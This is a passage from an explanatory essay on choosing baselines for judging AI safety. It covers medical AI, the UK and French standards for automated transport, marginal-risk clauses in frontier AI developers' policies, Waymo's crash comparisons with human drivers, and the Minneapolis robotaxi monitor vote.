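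An analyst can stop when no undiscovered effect could plausibly change the decision. The best option in the invented example beats a ban by 160 people, so an effect that might harm 20 is not worth a year's research. It also makes sense to start with the most direct effects because, as Rascoff and Revesz point out, the link between a regulation and a side effect is typically strong when the effect is direct and weaker when it depends on a chain of other events.

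Analysts can bias a comparison of risks by choosing which effects to count. Someone who wants to ban a system can count only its errors, and someone who wants to sell it can keep adding benefits until they outweigh the errors. Agreeing on the list of effects before anyone estimates them would make both harder to do.

### Victims nobody can identify

If an AI system prescribes a fatal dose, its advice is on record and the family can find out what happened, but if someone dies of a stroke because nobody treated their blood pressure, the death certificate records a stroke, not the lack of treatment. Neidell and colleagues make the same point about Japan, where they could estimate how many deaths higher prices caused but could not identify which deaths those were.

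In the invented example, 240 of the unseen patients come to harm if they use the AI. The AI's records could show who all of them are, even though many might have come to harm without it. If the service bans the AI, 400 come to harm. The ban is responsible for 160 of those cases, but nobody can say which ones. Newspapers could therefore report 240 victims of the AI and none of the ban, although the ban does more harm.

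An official who approves a dangerous AI system may have to explain the decision to the families of the people it killed, but will rarely hear from anyone after refusing a good one.

People harmed when a technology is withheld are sometimes visible. In 1988, people with AIDS protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They knew they were ill and which drugs they were waiting for. But someone whose clinic has no AI tool usually doesn't know that it would have caught a mistake in their treatment.

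Penda could identify some of these patients because, during the 2025 study, it also ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians who did not have access and recorded the alerts they would have seen. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart, died. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending a closer check of the heart and lungs, but the clinician couldn't see them. According to Korom and colleagues, the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. A baby in the group with the tool also died. The tool had produced red alerts recommending oxygen, but the clinician may not have noticed them.

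## Choosing the baseline for comparison

Two people can agree about how often a system harms someone and still disagree about deploying it, because they are comparing it with different alternatives. Penda compared clinicians with and without an AI tool, which suited its own patients because they see a clinician either way. A village without a clinic would need a different comparison.

### One system and eight baselines

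Suppose an AI system treats minor illnesses on its own and seriously harms 30 of every 1,000 patients. With these invented figures, it is safer than some alternatives and more dangerous than others:

| Baseline | Patients seriously harmed per 1,000 | Is the AI system safer? |
|---|---|---|
| The average doctor | 40 | Yes |
| A careful and competent doctor | 25 | No |
| The trainee on night duty, whom the system would actually replace | 60 | Yes |
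| The best specialist available | 10 | No |
| A doctor using the system | 20 | No |
| No care at all | 100 | Yes |
| The clinic's previous software | 35 | Yes |
| A rival company's system | 28 | No |

The average doctor is a natural baseline for patients who see whoever happens to be free. If the system replaced doctors at random, harm would fall from 40 to 30 per 1,000. But most people in a group can perform better than its average. Suppose 90% of drivers crash once per million miles, while the other 10%, who are drunk, tired or reckless, crash 11 times. If they all drive the same distance, the average is two crashes per million miles (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11). A driverless car that crashed 1.5 times per million miles would be safer than the average but more dangerous than 90% of drivers.

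Courts and professional bodies already judge practitioners against a careful and competent one. A surgeon can't excuse a mistake by pointing out that drunk surgeons make more of them. And a careful driver who buys a driverless car is replacing her own driving, not the average driver's. But this baseline can rule out a system that is safer than the people who now do the work, such as the trainee in the table.

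The best specialist is a fair baseline in a teaching hospital where patients can see that specialist, but most patients never will. Comparing the system with a doctor who uses it helps show whether the system should work alone. Wu and colleagues found that the doctor doesn't always improve the result.

The right baseline for people whom no clinician sees is no care, as with the 4,000 in the earlier example of a health service with 10,000 patients. The previous software is often the easiest baseline to measure, since the clinic has records of its use with the same kinds of patients. A rival's system is a relevant baseline if the clinic would otherwise buy it.

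To predict whether deployment will reduce harm, we need to know what would happen without the system, which is usually a mixture:

b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

Each w is the share of patients who would otherwise get a particular alternative, and h is that alternative's rate of harm. If half of the patients would otherwise see an average doctor, 30% would see nobody and 20% would use the rival's system, b is 55.6 per 1,000, and the AI system nearly halves the harm. If 80% would otherwise see the best specialist and 20% an average doctor, b is 16 per 1,000, and the same system nearly doubles the harm.

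Regulators can rarely estimate these shares accurately before deployment. They may also think that people are entitled to a certain standard of care from anyone who does the job, regardless of who did it before. Both are reasons to keep a standard such as "careful and competent" alongside the prediction.

### The careful and competent driver in UK law

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses both kinds of baseline. A self-driving vehicle must travel "to an acceptably safe standard", and the Secretary of State for Transport must write a statement of principles for judging this. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

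A vehicle could meet either aim without meeting the other. The hypothetical car that crashes 1.5 times per million miles would make the roads safer if it replaced drivers at random, but it is less safe than a careful driver. Cars that drove as well as careful people could still make the roads more dangerous if they drew passengers off buses and added enough traffic.

The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, put forward three standards for driverless cars: a "careful and competent" driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The first is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

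In the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (June 2026), ministers proposed draft principles with a safety standard "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. They argued that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that setting one would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the proposed standard was too low, given what the machines can do. Participants in public workshops accepted it more readily once they understood that it demanded better driving than the average driver's. The government also rejected a zero-error standard, calling it "unrealistic to expect that AVs will have zero collisions".

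The draft contains no numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Showing that vehicles meet such a target would take a lot of data, and Britain has no large driverless fleets to supply it. Ministers would instead look at behaviour, such as whether the vehicle anticipates hazards and obeys traffic laws. They reason that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. But a vehicle could pass every behavioural test and still make mistakes that no human would. The annual monitoring required by the Act should eventually reveal such mistakes, but only after the vehicles are on the road.

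Two of the ten principles concern the baseline. Anyone who compares a vehicle with human drivers should use data from similar places and conditions, and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The vehicles should also not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, so a fleet could not offset many extra deaths among cyclists by saving more people in cars.

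The consultation closed in September. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), by the transport technology trade body ITS UK, supported the draft. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), ministers planned to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027. They cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses approve the statement.

### The French rail rule

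French law uses existing systems as the baseline for metros, trams and similar transport. A new system has to be at least as safe overall as existing ones that provide a comparable service. Engineers call this rule GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good".

The word "globally" lets designers trade one hazard against another. Suppose the platform-edge doors on a driverless metro line prevent five deaths a year from falls onto the track, but trap and kill one person a year. The line passes, even though the doors have introduced a new cause of death. A zero-error standard for platform doors would reject it.

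GAMAB is easy to apply to railways because a new metro line resembles older ones, which have long accident records. It gives no guidance about a system with no comparable predecessor. It is also only as demanding as the existing system, so a country with dangerous trains could meet the rule by building new ones that are just as dangerous.

### How people measure human error

Comparing an AI system with people requires knowing how often people err, and the measured rate depends heavily on how researchers look for errors. In a 2002 study, Elizabeth Flynn and colleagues checked 2,556 doses of medicine at 36 American hospitals and nursing facilities and confirmed 457 errors. Observers who watched staff give out the drugs detected 300 of these errors, reviewers who read the patients' charts detected 17, and staff reported one in their own incident reports.

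Anyone who relied on incident reports would have thought the staff were 300 times safer than the observers found them to be. The same problem can distort a comparison with AI. If a hospital checks every prescription an AI system writes but waits for doctors to report their own mistakes, the system will look more dangerous than the doctors even if it makes far fewer errors.

Road accident data have similar problems. According to the UK consultation paper, the official statistics may not represent the full range of collisions, and problems with some police forces' data make local comparisons unreliable.

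Experts also disagree about which bad outcomes count as errors. In a 2001 study, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had physicians review 111 deaths at American veterans' hospitals. The reviewers thought that better care might have prevented nearly 23% of the deaths among patients receiving active treatment. But they estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived at least three more months in good mental condition with better care. An AI company or a doctors' association could therefore make doctors look dangerous or almost perfect by choosing which figure to use as the baseline.

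Another common figure is the share of accidents that involve human error. In Britain it was 88% of recorded collisions in 2020, according to the consultation paper. Driverless cars would not necessarily prevent all of these collisions, because they make errors of their own and many collisions have several causes. The figure also doesn't measure how often people crash, so it could be just as high if collisions were very rare.

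Tests avoid some of these problems, since the researchers know the right answers and can give the same cases to doctors and machines. But a test can make doctors look worse than they are, for example if they can't consult the books and colleagues they normally rely on.

### Microsoft's diagnostic study

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced a study in *Science* that compared physicians with MAI-DxO, the company's diagnostic system. Each simulated case starts with a short patient description. The physician or the AI then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to name a diagnosis, while a separate language model supplies findings from the case file.

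MAI-DxO was right in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and physicians with textbooks and online references were right in 36%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

Without references, physicians got 22% of the hard cases right. Giving them their usual books and websites reduced the AI's lead from 61 percentage points to 47. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), used only the weaker baseline. Its 21 physicians worked through cases from a set of 56 without search engines, which could have led them to the published answers. They were right 19.9% of the time on average, and the best scored 41%.

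All 21 physicians were generalists, who would normally send a patient with a mysterious cancer to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with a single physician or a hospital's whole team. The 2026 study still compared a simulated team with physicians working alone. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five, including one member who challenges the leading diagnosis and another who objects to wasteful tests. It would be useful to know how a real team, or a physician using MAI-DxO, would score.

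The hard cases also included no healthy patients, so the 2025 study could not measure false alarms. These can reverse a comparison. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people with headaches have a dangerous disease, and the test that confirms it seriously injures one person in 20:

| | Doctor | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people correctly suspected (of 10) | 5 | 8 |
| Healthy people wrongly suspected (of 990) | 10 | 99 |
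| People sent for the test | 15 | 107 |
| Expected injuries from the test | 0.75 | 5.35 |

The AI system finds three more sick people than the doctor but injures between four and five more people. A study that included only the 10 sick people would show only that the system found 80% of them and the doctor found 50%.

The scores also don't measure patient outcomes, because the patients were simulated and nobody treated them. The press release for a different study, published in Science, claimed that AI had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, raised the related objection that the task was to suggest possible diagnoses as a second opinion, without making decisions in real time or managing patients. Microsoft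 plans a study at a Boston hospital that will compare MAI-DxO's assessments of real patients with those of physicians.

A lead of 33 to 47 points still matters. Many patients see one generalist and have no specialist within reach, so a lone physician is a realistic baseline for them. Nori and colleagues mention remote and poorly resourced settings in particular. For a patient at a large hospital, the same scores are much less useful for deciding whether to prefer the AI.

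### Safer cars or safer streets

Some critics think even a fair comparison with humans sets too low a standard. In *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (2026), Luiza Hatlestad, a climate campaigner, argues that slower streets and better public transport would do more for safety than driverless taxis. Hoboken, New Jersey, has had no traffic deaths since 2017, she writes, and Helsinki went a full year without one, largely by slowing its traffic. She adds that robotaxis put more cars on the road. Waymo's cars drove 121 million miles in California over 18 months, nearly half of them without a passenger.

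Two successful cities can't tell us how well the same measures would work in San Diego, which is much more spread out than Hoboken. But suppose Hatlestad is right about their effects. These invented figures give a city's annual road deaths under four policies:

| | Streets as they are | Slower streets |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 40 |
| Driverless cars | 60 | 24 |

Slower streets prevent more deaths than driverless cars do, but the city can have both, and the safest policy in the table combines them. Hatlestad herself writes that slower streets save lives "no matter who or what is driving".

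Her argument concerns which options people consider. A comparative standard can only identify the best option on the list, so comparing only human drivers and driverless cars won't reveal that slower streets would save more lives. She is right that a city council should include slower streets among its options. But the figures still show driverless cars doing better than human drivers on those streets.

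Refusing driverless cars makes sense if approving them would get in the way of something better. The cars might take passengers and revenue from buses, or persuade voters that the streets no longer need fixing. Suppose the city has a probability p of slowing its streets if it refuses driverless cars, and no chance of doing so if it approves them. Refusal then leads to an expected 100 − 60p deaths a year and approval to 60, so refusal is better only if p is above two-thirds.

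The right baseline also depends on who is deciding. An agency that licenses vehicles has no power to run buses or lower speed limits, so it has to take the likely state of the streets as given. The city council can make those changes, so it has less excuse for leaving them out of the comparison.

### Marginal risk in AI developers' policies

For the most capable general-purpose models, the baseline is often other models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers often evaluate AI against people or systems that nobody formally certified. Developers then make a marginal argument for safety, that the new system is "no worse than baseline". If the baseline was not acceptably safe, this argument does not show that the new system is.

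Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond a chosen baseline, such as the risk from models already on the market. OpenAI used this concept in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might relax its requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

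Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar provision, on the grounds that the risk attributable to Anthropic would be small in such a case. If it used the provision, the company would have to acknowledge the total risk from AI and press the U.S. government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that, according to Time magazine, committed it to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

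There is a good argument for counting only the risk a new model adds to what already exists. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, a second model with the same information gives a poisoner almost nothing new. Withholding the second model would deprive honest users of its benefits and protect hardly anyone.

But two companies can both use this argument. Suppose the chance of a major attack each year is 1% without any advanced model, and 5% if either company or both release one. If one company releases its model, the other adds no risk by releasing its own. So if each releases because it expects the other to, each can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero compared with its rival, even though together they have raised the chance of an attack from 1% to 5%.

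### Baseline drift

Comparing with rivals can also let risk grow step by step. Suppose every company follows a rule that a new model may be at most 10% riskier than the models already on the market. The riskiest permitted model then becomes the baseline for the next round. After n rounds, the risk is the original risk multiplied by 1.1ⁿ:

| Rounds of releases | Risk with a moving baseline | Risk with a fixed baseline |
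|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.10 |
| 16 | 4.59 | 1.10 |

With a moving baseline, risk more than doubles after eight rounds, even though every company obeys the rule. At four rounds a year, that takes two years.

This drift can happen without any company planning it. Even a rule that permits no increase in risk can produce it if the tests are too crude to detect a 10% difference, because developers will then honestly report that each model is as safe as the last. Under GAMAB, if each new railway has to be at least as safe as the one before and then becomes the reference for the next, risk can in principle fall or stay the same but never rise. In practice, this also depends on being able to measure small differences.

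Medical researchers call this problem biocreep. A trial can show that a new drug is "non-inferior", meaning not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. Suppose the original drug cures 60% of patients, the margin is 5 percentage points, and researchers test each new drug only against the one before it. The fourth successor could cure as few as 40%. If 40% of patients recover without treatment, that drug does nothing, even though it passed its trial. Researchers can prevent this by comparing every new drug with the original or, where it is ethical, with a placebo.

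### Fixed baselines

The equivalent for AI is to compare every release with the same reference point, such as the risk before any model had the dangerous ability. The 10% allowance can then be used up only once.

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers who sign it skip some duties, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared or have gone through a full risk assessment, and the developer must have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This limits drift in the baseline because a rival's reckless release does not automatically become the new standard. However, an older model can qualify without a full assessment, so the reference may be less safe than its name suggests.

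A fixed baseline also fits ordinary risk management better. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later judge the risk against them. A company that waits to see what its rivals release lets those rivals set part of its criteria.

Fixed baselines have their own faults. They can become too strict, as when better vaccines make the information a model provides about a virus less dangerous. They can also become too lenient. For example, a new car that was only as safe as the cars of 1970 would be unacceptable today. A company that keeps to a fixed limit after a rival has broken it may also give up a useful product without making anyone safer.

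Developers can reduce the last problem by reporting both the risk each release adds to what is already available and the total increase in risk since a fixed date. If the added risk is small but the total is large, holding back one more model will achieve little, but the industry as a whole has added too much risk, and a single company can't correct that. In the example of the two companies, a regulator could prevent the increase from 1% to 5% by applying the same limit to both, since neither could then justify its release by pointing to the other's.

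## Driverless cars: how a comparison is measured

More outcome data exists for driverless cars than for any other use of AI, and it can be compared with decades of police records of human drivers on the same streets. Most of the data comes from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

### Waymo's figures

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. The latest figures go up to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are approximate, because they are worked out from the percentages and differences that Waymo reports:

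| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer (55) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer (357) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer (841) |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Its advantage is largest at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. Its advantage is smaller in rear-end crashes (88 against 169), which now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

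The company has an interest in the result, but it takes its crash counts from reports that federal law requires. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

### How the Insurance Institute counted crashes

Federal rules used to require companies to report almost any contact involving an automated vehicle, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Half of human drivers' crashes go unreported to the police, as do a third of those that injure someone. Comparing the raw counts would therefore make automated vehicles look much worse than they are.

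Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with this by reading the reports. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. Their method had four steps:

1. They merged duplicate reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, that happened while a person was driving, or that weren't really crashes. After they dropped two incomplete reports, 736 crashes remained.
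3. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the rest.
4. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both.

Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes while driving without a human. No other company publishes its mileage, so the researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between 60% and 75%.

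The result depends heavily on step 3, in which the researchers judged which of the 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars were serious enough to count. Counting all of them gives 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate, while counting only the 25 clear cases gives 0.5. But the conclusion would reverse only if the researchers had misjudged many incidents. For Waymo to match human drivers, 203 of the incidents would have to be reportable, so the researchers would have wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 they excluded.

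Some evidence suggests they dismissed too many crashes. Across all companies, 16% of the crashes they judged too minor to report had some police involvement. If that share holds for Waymo and all those crashes belong in the count, its rate rises to about 2.3 crashes per million miles, which is still 44% below the human rate.

### Why the two comparisons differ

Waymo's 95% and the Institute's 68% cover crashes of different severity, so the results are closer than they look. Two-thirds of the 64 crashes in the Institute's study injured nobody. For crashes with injuries, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure of 82%.

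The results for individual cities differ more. In the Institute's study, Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco.

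Much of the difference comes from the human baselines. These are the two sources' rates of injury crashes for human drivers, per million miles:

| | IIHS | IIHS, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

Waymo assumes that the police hear about only 68% of injury crashes, so it raises the human crash rate to make up for the rest. Teoh and colleagues don't make this correction. The middle column applies it to their figures, which removes almost the whole difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles.

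In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is still 3.6 times the Institute's. Both sources leave out freeways, but the Institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Dense neighborhoods generally have more crashes, so the Institute's 35% probably understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco. It is hard to say by how much, because the official mileage data for the area also changed sharply in 2024, and Teoh and colleagues suspect an error. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own human baseline, but would be 64% below the Institute's corrected one.

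Empty cars complicate both comparisons. In the Institute's study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody inside, and those crashes were less likely to injure anyone. Empty cars can't explain most of the difference, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's rate of airbag crashes is also 82% lower.

But empty miles matter when a passenger would otherwise have driven herself. If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, as nearly half of Waymo's recently were in California, carrying her one mile takes two miles of driving. The 82% reduction in injury crashes then shrinks to 64% for each mile she travels. If she would otherwise have taken a taxi, 82% is closer to the truth, since taxis also drive around empty.

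The sources also cover different years. The Institute's data stop at the end of 2024 and include 50 million Waymo miles, less than a fifth of the current total.

Both use the average driver as the baseline, which is easier to beat than the careful and competent driver of UK law. Waymo says there is no reliable record of how far sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate for these cities. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re have made one stricter comparison, using injury claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so the age of the cars people drive explains little of its advantage.

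### How many miles a rare harm requires

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without killing anyone. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths in n miles is

e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. We can therefore be 95% confident that r is below 3/n.

Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does better, it would need to drive 250 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.000000012). More common harms need much less driving. The table uses Waymo's human baselines for the first three rows and the Institute's for fatal crashes, and assumes a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, slightly less than Waymo (2026) reported in June:

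| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1 to 2 days |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 4 weeks |
| Death | 0.022 | 136 million | 34 weeks |

The last row works out to 2.2 per 100 million miles, higher than the national rate of 1.2. The row's figure leaves out freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile, and counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, so a collision between two cars counts twice.

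Even cars that killed half as many people per mile as human drivers do would have only a 22% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. A regulator who required that record would usually make the mistake of rejecting them. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

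### Deaths in crashes involving Waymo

Waymo's driverless cars have traveled more than 250 million miles, and at least two people have died in crashes involving them. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the first fatal crash, in San Francisco in January 2025. An empty Waymo was waiting in a line of cars at a red light when a speeding SUV hit the line, killing one person and injuring five. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, and another car then hit him. Neither death appears to have been Waymo's fault, but both belong in the comparison because the figures for human drivers also include crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong.

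At the Institute's human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about five fatal crashes in the 220 million miles they had driven by March 2026. If the two known crashes were the only ones in that time, Waymo had fewer than expected. But a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had two or fewer about 14% of the time. The evidence therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Waymo itself says it hasn't driven far enough to tell.

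The 95% reduction in serious crashes doesn't show how much deaths have fallen. Among human drivers, roughly a tenth of crashes in that category are fatal. Waymo has had only three such crashes, presumably including both of its fatal ones, so its deaths may have fallen by much less than its serious injuries. Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a developer's simulation is weaker evidence than actual driving.

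### What an average leaves out

Some dangerous driving never appears in crash statistics. Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing, and in December 2025 the company recalled its software over the problem. A car that stops on a railway crossing and moves off before the train comes would not be counted either. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, criticizes the Institute's study for this reason in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), citing July 4, when dozens of Waymos jammed streets in the city.

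A comparison can leave out even a serious crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined the 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was involved and someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In the most dramatic, a Waymo took a wrong turn onto a freeway it wasn't equipped to use and stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, so the crash doesn't count in Waymo's comparison, which also excludes freeways. The rule about contact is fair in that police records treat human drivers the same way. But if driverless cars stop in strange places more often than people do, the rule will leave out some of the harm they cause.

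Freeways have since become Waymo's main regulatory problem. According to the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver*, 13 of its cars reportedly entered closed construction zones on freeways in Phoenix and the Bay Area in April and May 2026. The company recalled almost 3,900 vehicles. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three more cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 on November 5. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

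Waymo has driven too few miles on freeways for a comparison, which weakens that reply. Its 82% figure therefore can't show that the ban was a mistake. A car among road workers could easily kill someone, and an earlier fix had failed. The ban is also much less strict than a zero-error standard, since Waymo can keep driving on other streets and can return to freeways once it corrects the problem.

Averages over time can hide changes too. Waymo combines all its software versions because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyze. Suppose a faulty update made its cars as likely as human drivers to injure someone, and Waymo took a week to notice. This would cause about 12 extra injury crashes, but the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%.

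A fault can also affect every car at once, which doesn't happen with human drivers. In April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A sensible regulator would want recent figures as well as the long-run average, and a way to withdraw an update quickly.

### The RAND model of early and late deployment

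In 2017, when there was almost no crash data on driverless cars, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, modeled how safe the cars should be before people use them widely. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compared introducing the cars in 2020, when only 10% safer than the average driver, with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the futures they modeled, introducing them early saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades. Waymo cites the model as a reason not to wait for perfect technology.

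A simplified example shows why starting early can win, and when it doesn't. Imagine a city with 100 road deaths a year that switches all its driving to machines at once:

| Policy | Deaths over 10 years |
|---|---|
| Start now with cars 10% safer, which improve by 10 percentage points a year up to 90% | 460 |
| Wait five years for cars that are 90% safer | 550 |
| Start now with cars 10% safer, which never improve | 900 |

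Deploying driverless cars early is better only if the cars keep improving, and it has no advantage if developers can improve them just as fast on test tracks and in simulations.

Events have not followed the model closely. Waymo opened its service to the public in 2020, but its cars covered only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix that year. By the time it had a large fleet, its cars were already far more than 10% safer than human drivers, so nobody had to choose between slightly safer cars and a long wait. The model's large savings in lives also depended on widespread use, and Waymo still has only about 4,000 cars in a country with 298 million registered vehicles, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*.

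There is also little sign so far that more driving has made Waymo's cars safer relative to people. Their reduction in injury crashes was 82% both at the end of 2025 and six months later. Waymo expanded into harder areas meanwhile, so the software may have improved while the driving became more difficult.

A company that puts self-driving cars on the road too soon can lose the chance to improve them if one terrible crash destroys public trust. Waymo's rival Uber ended its self-driving program after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023 a car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, another rival, dragged a woman about 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked her into its path, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road that month. This risk is a reason to demand good evidence before deployment, but it doesn't require waiting for cars that never crash.

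### The Minneapolis proposal

On October 1, 2026, the Minneapolis City Council voted to require a human monitor in every robotaxi. From October 2027, the monitor would have had to hold a driver's license, have immediate access to the steering and brakes, and earn at least the minimum wage. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the rule. The council's attempt to override the veto won seven of the nine votes it needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Supporters said they would try again.

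Supporters wanted to protect thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers from losing work, and council member Jamal Osman argued that money spent on Waymo rides would leave the city. They also wanted some basic protection because Minnesota has no rules for driverless cars and it is unclear who is responsible when one crashes. In MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026), a spokesperson for Frey calls the measure "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to overrule the city. Frey wants the state to regulate instead. Waymo also called the measure a ban in practice and said its service could help people who can't drive.

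Crash data can test the argument about safety but not the argument about jobs, which would apply equally to a car that never crashed. If paying a monitor made the service too expensive to run, passengers would ride with human drivers instead. At the Institute's rates, that would mean about 28 more reportable crashes for every 10 million miles.

But those rates come from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow. Nobody yet knows how its driverless cars would compare with human drivers in a Minneapolis winter. That is a good reason to keep monitors for a winter or two while Waymo collects data, as it has been doing there voluntarily, but a much weaker reason to require them permanently.

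A monitor can also make mistakes. In January 2026 a safety driver for another company, May Mobility, fell asleep in Atlanta with his hand resting on the steering wheel. The car couldn't turn, and it hit a fire hydrant.

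## Supervision and staged release instead of a ban

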